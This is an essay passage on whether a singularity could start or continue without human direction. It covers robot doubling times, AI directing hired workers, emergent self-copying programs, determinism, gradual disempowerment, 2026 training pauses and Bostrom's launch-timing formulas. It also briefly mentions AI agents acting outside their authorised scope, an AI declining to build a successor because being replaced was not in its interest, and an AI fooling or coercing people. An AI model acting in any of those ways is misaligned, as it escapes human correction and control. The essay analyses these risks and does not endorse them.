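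In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast this could happen using 2022 figures for American manufacturers, which added about half as much value that year as their buildings and equipment were worth. If all of that output went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. AI management might cut this to a year or less.

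They also estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that works day and night might do $240,000 worth of manual work a year and cost $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, which lengthens the estimate, but free AI labour shortens it, and they again arrive at about a year. The estimate is not precise, since elsewhere in the paper they say "a few years". The number of robots in the world last took six years to double.

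In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), who works for the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure from official tables of what 402 American industries buy from each other. He assumes that AI can already do all human work and treats robots as one more product. He calculates that if such an economy reinvested all its output, it would double about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If it reinvested half, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy can't grow this way because it would have no workers to staff the new factories.

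The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their first method, and both estimates rely on American data about capital and output. Binder's figure is also for an economy that is already fully automated. Starting from today's economy, he expects total production to take several years to double. He expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then double again in another two.

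The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble things from the bottom up. Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. But animals don't have to build chip plants to reproduce, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that fruit flies may be too simple a model. They also extrapolate from how costs have fallen with experience in other industries. Their middle case gives a doubling time of a few hours by the time robots fill the Earth. Their aggressive case gives less than a second, which is a good reason not to extend these trends so far.

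### A million robots

If there were a million capable robots and their number doubled every year, there would be about a billion after ten years. If doubling took three years, reaching a billion would take thirty. Voters would have several elections before the slower process got very far, but the faster one could transform a country's industry within one government's term.

Now suppose that every robot needs a certain bearing, and that the initial supply is enough for ten million robots, a tenfold surplus, but grows by only 20 per cent a year. The surplus allows fast growth for about four and a half years, until there are about 23 million robots. After that, the number of robots can grow by only 20 per cent a year. It reaches 62 million after ten years, instead of a billion, and takes about 25 years from the start to reach a billion.

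The supply of bearings may not keep growing so slowly. If robots can build bearing factories, they will presumably build more as soon as bearings run short, and engineers may design a robot that needs fewer of them. Binder's calculation includes this kind of reallocation. He also argues that if one task in twenty still requires people, moving everyone to those tasks would let production grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

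But that assumes people can easily move to the missing task. A former lorry driver can't immediately start adjusting lithography lenses. Binder's tables measure machines by cost, but a machine that is a small item in the national accounts can still be impossible to replace. If the bottleneck is something like ASML's newest system, extra robots won't help until AI has learned what ASML's engineers know.

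Energy sets a more distant limit. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion robots that each use as much power as a human body. If a population of one million robots doubled every year, it would reach that limit within 27 years.

### The robots of 2026

Robots are the weakest part of the hardware loop so far. Binder argues that the physical machines have been good enough for decades. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons use them to operate. He points out that an AI able to do every remote job could also control such machines. Current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

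Humanoid robots are still some way from being able to repair a power station. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one, but these prices don't show how useful the robots are. By 2025, all makers together had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Cotra, who is optimistic about them, says that companies are making thousands or tens of thousands of units, and that they are "not very useful right now".

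She suspects the main problem is robots' brains, which AI research is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are at least as much of a problem. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it. A human body also lasts for decades and heals when cut, whereas a robot may need to go back to the factory when a motor in its elbow wears out.

Repair matters a great deal because robots that build other robots must replace their losses before their numbers can grow. If each robot builds one new robot a year but lasts only six months, the number of robots shrinks, however intelligent the AI directing them is.

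Lee is sceptical partly because simpler robots have spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship robots delivered lunches, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough. Starship is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held them back. Automation would benefit a chip factory much more than a lunch delivery service, so the comparison may be too pessimistic for the industries that matter most to AI.

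Lee also expects companies to prefer specialised robots that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, and to have a person do the rest. Production would be much cheaper but would still depend on people. For example, a robot that welds car doors perfectly can't climb a telephone pole to replace a cable.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They agree on much of the evidence that would change their minds, including how many humanoid robots there are, what the robots can do and, especially for Lee, how much they cost to repair. Cotra also allows for a route without humanoids, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory work and develops tiny self-replicating machines, and the number of robots would be weak evidence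 about progress on that route.

### People as hired hands

Hay treats willing people as one of the two ways around the hardware problem. An AI wouldn't necessarily need to convince them that a singularity was a good idea, because it could offer them jobs. A machinist who makes valves for a supplier of a supplier of a chip company usually doesn't know what they are for, and would have no particular reason to ask whether a person or an AI placed the order.

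In the first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's account, workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises them as they work. An episode summary by Rodriguez describes superintelligences coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones, as a step towards robots. Paying people and instructing them by phone would be much easier than hacking their brain implants to use their bodies like robots, which Hay worried an AI might do.

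In that case, people would still do the work but might no longer direct it. Human direction ends only when nobody can change the goals or stop the work. An AI giving the instructions isn't enough to end it. A warehouse worker who takes orders from a scheduling program, for example, still works for a company whose managers can switch the program off. Elias compares people who had lost that control to the bacteria in our gut, which we would struggle to live without but which don't decide where we go.

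Unlike the bacteria, people can refuse to cooperate. Lee thinks AI could in principle run a society in which people followed its instructions through earpieces, at least a decade before robots could do everything. But he doubts that people would put up with it, and he thinks it would take tens of millions of them, because a modern economy depends on jobs as different as mining in Chile and running cable through crawl spaces.

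An AI that needed tens of millions of people probably could not fool or force them all for long, and a strike at a few fabs might be enough to stop the growth. Cotra therefore cares less about the date when AI needs nobody than about how the number of people it needs falls before then. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI would need only a small group who were desperate, frightened or well paid, and it would make no difference if everyone else refused.

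## Whether it could start or continue without anyone choosing it

People can refuse to work for an AI only if they notice that there is something to refuse. A singularity might begin by accident, or result from thousands of separate decisions whose combined effect nobody considered. Once under way, it might continue because everyone who could stop expected somebody else to carry on if they did.

### Networks that wake up

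Large computer networks seem to need the least planning of the four routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge described. In 1993 he thought the internet was advancing faster than any other way of joining people to machines, and might bring about the singularity first. His example was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. Its members gave system administrators so much help that he thought the computers of the day would have broken down under their own complexity without it. He also wrote that if enough ordinary objects contained computers, it might seem as if our artefacts as a whole "had suddenly wakened".

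Vinge doesn't explain how a network would wake up. A discussion group knows more than any of its members, but that doesn't mean a large enough group becomes a mind.

Heylighen offers a mechanism, stigmergy, in which individuals cooperate without meaning to because each changes an environment they share. Ants that find food leave a scent on the way, other ants follow it and add more, and the useful trails get stronger. On the web, people who find a good page after a long search often link to it, so the next person finds it sooner, and Google counts such links when it ranks pages. Most Wikipedia contributors never meet, but they correct each other's text, and the better passages tend to survive. Heylighen argues that any medium that stores the changes people make will tend to start coordinating those people, even if nobody designed it to. He expects the web and its users to develop into a superintelligent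 "global brain".

The theory explains fairly well how an encyclopedia can grow without a master plan, but it is less convincing about superintelligence. Ant trails improve because the scent marks a route to food, which the colony needs. Links mark pages that people thought worth linking to, so the web gets better at offering them such pages. It isn't clear why this would also make it better at designing computers. At most, the global brain would have nobody in charge of the whole. It would still involve people, who are part of it and who built the web, the ranking formula and Wikipedia's software.

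### Programs that nobody wrote

An experiment at Google comes closer to a spontaneous origin. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer with random code to see whether self-copying programs would appear. They used a version of Brainfuck, a tiny programming language, modified so that programs could overwrite themselves and each other. Only ten of the 256 possible values of a byte were instructions, and the computer skipped nearly all the others.

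Each "soup" contained 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes. In every round, or epoch, the computer paired the programs at random, ran each pair as one program, and then separated the two halves. The programs had no task, and the computer did not score them.

In many of the soups, a program eventually appeared that copied itself over its partner, whatever the partner contained. Its copies did the same until they filled most of the soup. This happened within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 soups. In one run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced byte by byte, the first lasting line of copies began after about 2,350 epochs.

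Some self-copying programs might have been there from the start by luck. To check, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran another 1,000 soups for only 128 epochs and saw three takeovers. When they planted a self-copying program they had written, it took over 22 per cent of the time in the same period, so a lucky start could explain only a small share of the takeovers. Random mutations weren't necessary either, since about half the soups had a takeover without them. They concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs rewrite one another.

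Two years later, members of the same team largely withdrew that explanation. The first experiment could detect self-copying programs only after they had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that can test a single program by checking whether it can copy itself five times in a row next to random partners. This let them compare the soup with drawing programs at random.

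| Method | Programs tested before the first self-copying one, on average |
|---|---|
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it is the distance between matching positions in the two programs. With a well-chosen mixture of bytes, a self-copying program appears by chance sooner than it does through interaction. The program still needs interaction to spread.

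These programs are very far from a superintelligence. Finding one in 29 million random programs takes about as much luck as guessing three particular bytes, which have about 17 million possible values. Each further byte required multiplies the search by up to 256. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest self-copying program they could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version. No self-copying program arose in either version, even after billions of executions. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, finding the program would take around 10^60 random programs. A program that could do AI research would presumably need many more than 25 bytes.

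Evolution reached human intelligence in small steps. But programs in the soups succeed only by copying themselves, and more complex programs aren't always better at it. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the instructions of a real processor, the Z80, better copiers replaced earlier ones several times. When they used the instructions of another, the 8080, the winners always seemed to be the same two bytes repeated, and nothing more elaborate followed, perhaps because the short version worked so well. They list how much complexity can arise this way as an open question.

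Even these programs have a human origin in the sense used here, because people built the computer, chose the language and set up the pairing. A more likely accident is that a company trains a model to write better code and only later discovers that the model improves its successors faster than the research gets harder. Nobody knows exactly when a model would reach that point. Vinge imagined the researchers protesting afterwards that they were "just tweaking some parameters". People would then have started the singularity without meaning to.

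### Technology that follows its own course

Some writers think that all modern technology develops this way, and that people only appear to direct it. The French thinker Jacques Ellul attributed this to what he called technique, which *The Sociology of Technique* defines as the rational method by which organisations reach their goals as efficiently as possible. It includes offices and training schemes as well as machines. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul lists "automatism of technical choice", "self-augmentation" and autonomy among its characteristics. Roughly, automatism means that once people can measure which method works best, they adopt it, so they hardly have a choice. Self-augmentation is growth through countless small improvements by people who don't direct the whole. A translated passage in *Ellul and Technique* gives particular choices little significance and calls for a general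 change in habits or values.

But which method is most efficient depends on what people count. A hospital that counts patients seen per hour will buy different machines from one that counts patients still alive after five years. Ellul's defenders can reply that technology influences what we count. The political theorist Langdon Winner calls this "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio explains as adjusting human ends to suit the available means. For example, an AI company might start with research questions whose answers a computer can check, because its models are good at those, and gradually come to see them as the important ones.

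Winner's position is more careful than Ellul's. In *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, he calls it naive to think that technology develops only through an internal dynamic, and finds "obvious wisdom" in the reply that its social and economic setting matters. In a passage from *Autonomous Technology* (1977) quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he suggests asking "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?" He wants to know whether certain constraints determine how a technological society runs, whoever is nominally in power.

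That question is easier to investigate than Ellul's claim. Suppose we replaced the heads of all the AI companies with other competent people. If the new heads soon made the same decisions, people would still be choosing at every point, but it would make little difference who they were. Someone might still be able to change the constraints, for example by passing a law that applied to every company.

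### Is the future of AI already settled?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that laws couldn't change much either. The essay comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They think physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed which technologies we will develop, and roughly in what order. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way.

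Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for making aluminium without knowing of each other. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Civilisations that had no contact also developed similar things. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues add that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

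Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, we would still have cheap aluminium. But Hall and Héroult both wanted to make aluminium and could expect to sell it, and no government was trying to stop them. They each still made a choice, even though they had the same reasons, and different laws or prices might have led both of them to choose differently. A list of inventions also leaves out everything that people could have invented but didn't.

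Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, names some of these gaps. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for carts, although Barnett and colleagues say that separate civilisations all developed the wheel. Greeks built a mechanical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. A determinist can answer that wheels and good concrete reached everyone in the end. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since any missing technology might still arrive later.

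Technologies that people have deliberately held back are a better test. Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but note that people could burn coal or gas instead. They argue that restraint failed where a technology had no good substitute. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, which spread over the internet within five years.

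They admit that human cloning looks like a real exception, since it has been feasible for about a generation and nobody has developed it. They argue that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country any advantage, so there has been little reason to break the ban. I find this convincing, and it makes cloning a poor precedent for AI, which can bring benefits within months. But it also weakens their thesis. As Drago notes, they start by claiming that technologies appear almost by themselves, and end by claiming this only for technologies that bring a quick and decisive advantage.

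Nuclear weapons are their main example of such a technology, but the history is less one-sided than they suggest. More than eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Many others could have built them and decided not to, and South Africa built some and then gave them up, even though the weapons have no real substitute. Similar restraint may not help much with a singularity, though. Limiting the bomb to nine countries makes the world safer than if every country had it, but one country with a self-improving AI might be enough to cause a singularity. On the other hand, an AI programme needs chips from a supply chain that few countries could copy, so other countries have more control over a holdout than they have over a country with its own uranium.

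Barnett and colleagues also concede that delay may be possible. This is a large concession, because a thirty-year delay would matter to almost everyone now alive. The order of inventions can matter too. Drago argues that nothing forces us to develop cyberattack tools before defensive ones. He also describes how governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal on price, as it does now.

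Drago's charge of hypocrisy is weaker. Mechanize ends its essay by advertising for software engineers, and he thinks that people who believed in inevitability wouldn't need to recruit. But people can be sure that something will happen eventually and still recruit others to make it happen sooner.

Believing that a technology is inevitable may help to bring it about. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote on simultaneous discovery, also described the self-fulfilling prophecy. His example, repeated in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and all withdraw their money. Similarly, if every AI company believes that its rivals will build superintelligence whatever it does, each has a reason to try to build it first. The resulting race would look like the one determinists predicted, even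 though it depended on what the companies believed about each other.

Jedlička prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote about military technology: technology opens a door, and people decide whether to go through. People also decide whether to open the door, so they could choose differently at two points. The metaphor works best for one person at one door. In a large crowd, the people behind may push those at the front through.

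### Every step chosen, the result unchosen

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control through ordinary, gradual progress in AI, while each company, voter and government made reasonable decisions. Most other accounts of losing control involve a sudden jump in AI ability or a plot by AI systems.

In their account, people keep institutions working for them deliberately, by voting, striking or buying from a different shop, and also as a side effect of being needed. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending, so companies must employ people and sell them what they want. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI did the work, the influence people have from being needed would shrink without anyone voting to remove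 it, and strikes would lose their force too. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Suppose that ten AI companies each have people approve every experiment, which makes a four-week round of research take five weeks. One company drops the approvals. After a year it has completed thirteen rounds, while the others have completed ten. The others will keep falling behind unless they drop the approvals too, and their investors will probably press them to do so. Eventually all ten companies have dropped the approvals, although they might all have preferred a rule that made everyone keep them.

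It may also be hard to go back. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will soon have it. If students decide in 2027 that there is no future in checking AI research, few people will be able to check it in 2035, even if the models turn out to need checking.

People would presumably notice some of this and object, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures spread from one area to another. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profit on lobbying and changing public opinion, and so make more profit. They write that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

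Jedlička objects that all the feedback in this story goes one way. In the story, every change makes the next loss of influence more likely, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, new technologies have provoked resistance and political conflict, which changed how people used them. Jedlička even expects a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect a technological one. I think this objection is right about the story but less damaging to the argument. Kulveit and colleagues could still be right even if many people resist, as long as the opposition loses, which is plausible in some countries and much less so in others.

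In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit doesn't think the outcome is fixed. He grants that humanity is not very good at acting together yet, but thinks it is getting better, and that a civilisation acting deliberately could choose its technological path. He suspects that people who have staked their careers and fortunes on replacing human labour will try hard not to see that there is a choice.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and not defined by any single event. That seems the best description of how a singularity could lack human direction. It would require competition and the absence of a rule that binds all the competitors, but it wouldn't require technology to have a will of its own or history to have a fixed course.

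### What could stop it

Vinge didn't expect such a rule to work. He wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that the economic and military advantages of automation are so large that a country banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Chalmers thinks a ban or a lack of interest is more likely than a disaster or an energy shortage to prevent a singularity, though far from certain to do so. An AI system might also not want to build a more intelligent successor, because people designed it that way or because it concluded that being replaced was not in its interest. A single system that badly wanted a successor could keep the process going if it came first, but if it came later, other AI systems might be able to restrain it.

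In or before 2010, when the question was still hypothetical, Chalmers discussed an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent one. They thought trying to would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents acted outside their authorised scope several times and developers stopped some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September OpenAI stopped training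 its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions are good evidence that people can still stop a training run, which counts against the strongest forms of determinism. OpenAI gave up a planned release while Anthropic and Google were bringing out new models. Incentives don't all favour speed, because a company whose models can't be trusted may lose customers or face lawsuits. But the decisions are poor evidence that people could stop the whole industry, because each company stopped only its own work, usually for a few weeks, and the August pauses came after things had gone wrong.

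There was also pressure not to pause. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a close race, no company would have such a lead. Anthropic did pause some of its training six months later, so a company can stop without having promised to, but outsiders can't count on that happening.

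The American government has behaved much as the West Point cadets predicted. In late September President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The next day, current and recently departed employees of AI companies gave warnings to New York's city council, KSAT reported. A city council can't stop a training run in another state, but the hearing is the kind of opposition that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual scenarios.

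There is a small sign that the rivalry between countries could also ease. In September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Neither measure limits what anyone may build, but two governments would need something like them before agreeing on a limit.

People can stop a singularity from starting or continuing as long as they control the chips and the power, but at present no person or institution can make all the developers stop. Stopping them all may get harder as AI progress speeds up. If software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, a company that pauses for two weeks falls about 7 per cent behind a rival that doesn't. If progress were ten times as fast, the same pause would leave the rival's software about twice as efficient as the company's. A board might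 well accept the first gap but refuse the second, and it would have to decide within days.

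## Longer lives against the risk of extinction

A board that has only days to decide whether to pause AI development should have weighed the benefits and harms of delay beforehand. Delay gives researchers time to make AI safer. But about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing might have saved many of them.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these deaths against the risk that superintelligence kills everyone. He takes the person-affecting view and considers only what would be best for people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. He prefers this to some writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe.

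### The sum for people now alive

The average person has about forty years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. Suppose that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability x. The launch raises average life expectancy if

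(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If medicine added only twenty years, the 1,400 would become 60 and the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

The general version also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death now and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, so that life expectancy goes from 1/m₀ to 1/m₁. Let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching at once is then better than never launching if

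x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 33 to 67 per cent when people gain twenty years, but only from 97 to 98.6 per cent when they live to 1,400. A life that long is already worth so much in this calculation that improving it barely raises the limit.

Bostrom has since said that he didn't intend the simple calculation to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. It compares launching now with never launching, and leaves out the option of waiting.

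### How long to wait

Suppose that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage every year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. If p₀ is the risk today and s is the rate at which it falls, a launch after t years gives the average person

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−st)) / m₁

years of life. The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times the length of life afterwards. E(t) is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

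p\* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, p\* is about 19 per cent. At that risk, 814 of every 1,000 people alive could expect to survive an immediate launch. If they waited another year, about 25 would die in the meantime and 812 of the original 1,000 could expect to survive the launch, so waiting no longer helps. At a risk of 50 per cent, by contrast, waiting a year raises the number expected to survive from 500 to 536.

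The starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not the risk at which they should launch. The speed of safety research affects both. If research halves the risk every year, they should wait until the risk is about 3 per cent. If it cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, they should launch at 69 per cent, because most of them would die before the risk got much lower.

The best delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column after the third adds one assumption to the column before it.

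| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Counting life-years only | Discounting the future by 3% a year | Life after launch twice as good | Extra years worth less in a long life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
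| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31.4 years | 92.9 years | 44.2 years | 46.3 years |
| 95% | 10% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who recalculated the table found the slip, and the formula confirms it.)

Discounting means giving less weight to a year of life the further away it is. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years count for about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 count for about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching is 97 per cent if all years count equally, but 44 per cent with this discounting.

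People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom uses a formula from health economics in which the value of a life rises with the 0.74th power of its length. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin flip is a bad bet. But a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, so without discounting the highest acceptable risk is still 93 per cent. Somebody who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as forty would accept a risk of at most 50 per cent. Economists fitted such formulas to people's choices about lives of familiar length, and nobody knows whether they hold for a life of a thousand years.

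The best delay also differs between people. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about four months for somebody with ten years left to live, and nearly thirteen years for somebody with sixty years left. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain most from an early launch. He concludes that the best date is earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many moral philosophers think it should.

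One could reply that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from further years. On that view, the young have much more to lose than the old have to gain. Bostrom suspects that people find this plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the cure would remove. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged eighty or over how much of a year in their current health they would give up to live the rest in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most.

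### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) but before they release it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use it to help with the research. After a year or so they would have solved the easier problems, and progress would slow.

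In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for one more year, 10 per cent for the next five, and 2 per cent after that. The best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20 per cent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent. Both pauses end exactly when Bostrom assumes the risk starts to fall more slowly, and the same two figures recur throughout his results, so the advice to pause briefly depends on a schedule that nobody has measured.

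If people could also choose when AGI arrives, it would often be best to hurry. In the same scenario with a 20 per cent risk, they should build AGI at once and release it 1.3 years later. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then take care over releasing it.

Hurrying without then pausing could be worse than ignoring this advice altogether. If developers hurry and then pause, the scenario's 20 per cent risk falls to about 10 per cent by the launch. If they take the full five years and don't pause, it falls to about 12 per cent. If they hurry and then can't pause, it stays at 20 per cent. A developer that is ahead can pause until its rivals catch up, but Bostrom notes that present leads are a few months at most and that nobody is clearly in front.

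He also adds safety tests to the model, so that people decide when to launch as results come in. He assumes crude tests, which a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Even so, in the five-year scenario with an unknown starting risk, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. This works only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails a test.

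A badly designed pause could do harm. Bostrom's worries include secret military projects, a world government given too much power in order to enforce the pause, and a temporary pause that nobody ever lifts. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving while large training runs are on hold, making progress more sudden once they resume. For these reasons, he says his calculations don't support any particular policy.

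### What a count of life-years misses

Bostrom deliberately sets aside questions such as the interests of future generations, whether digital minds matter morally, and whether we live in a simulation. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this makes it too easy for Bostrom to disown his conclusions. Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies, but he chose which view to work out first. Häggström fears that politicians and AI executives will treat the result as permission to hurry.

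This is a fair worry about how people will use the paper, though it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong. Häggström's objections about preferences and consent are more fundamental. If ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to a thousand, he expects that most would find the question absurd and none would answer 95 per cent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody launched a superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

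Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that a patient makes the final decision about an operation but may still want somebody to work out the odds. That is reasonable, but unlike an operation on a patient who agreed to it, launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including those who had voted against it.

Kulveit objected in the same discussion that people want things that years of healthy life don't measure, such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. This seems plausible for relatives who are already alive, but the wish to have grandchildren one day, or for humanity to continue, has no obvious counterpart that favours hurrying. Bostrom left that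 wish for a separate study of extinction risk, which he says he may never write.

Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, thought the person-affecting view was a terrible basis for such a decision. He argued that any earlier generation that followed it would have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and we would probably not be here. The example is slightly unfair, because even the simple calculation requires a 3 per cent chance of success to justify a launch, and no medieval alchemist could have offered that. But by the same calculation, medieval people should have accepted an offer of a 5 per cent chance of living 1,400 years and a 95 per cent chance of extinction.

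Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but he would give it some seats in a "moral parliament", which divides influence over a decision among different moral views. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who may live in a million years. Habryka agreed, but replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

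Even a little concern for future people justifies a much longer delay. One reader reran Bostrom's model assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grows from eight months to eleven years. People could then expect to live about 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19. If they gave up half of their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case.

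The sum also ignores how the gains and losses fall on different people. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone does. So a launch that was certain to kill one person in five, and gave everyone else 1,400 years, would count the same as one with a 20 per cent chance of killing everybody. The first launch is better for humanity's survival, yet most people would call it mass murder, and it is hard to see why the gamble should be much more acceptable.

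The cure might not reach all the survivors either. If it reaches only one in ten, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years, and the limit on x is still 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten have accepted a risk of death for no benefit.

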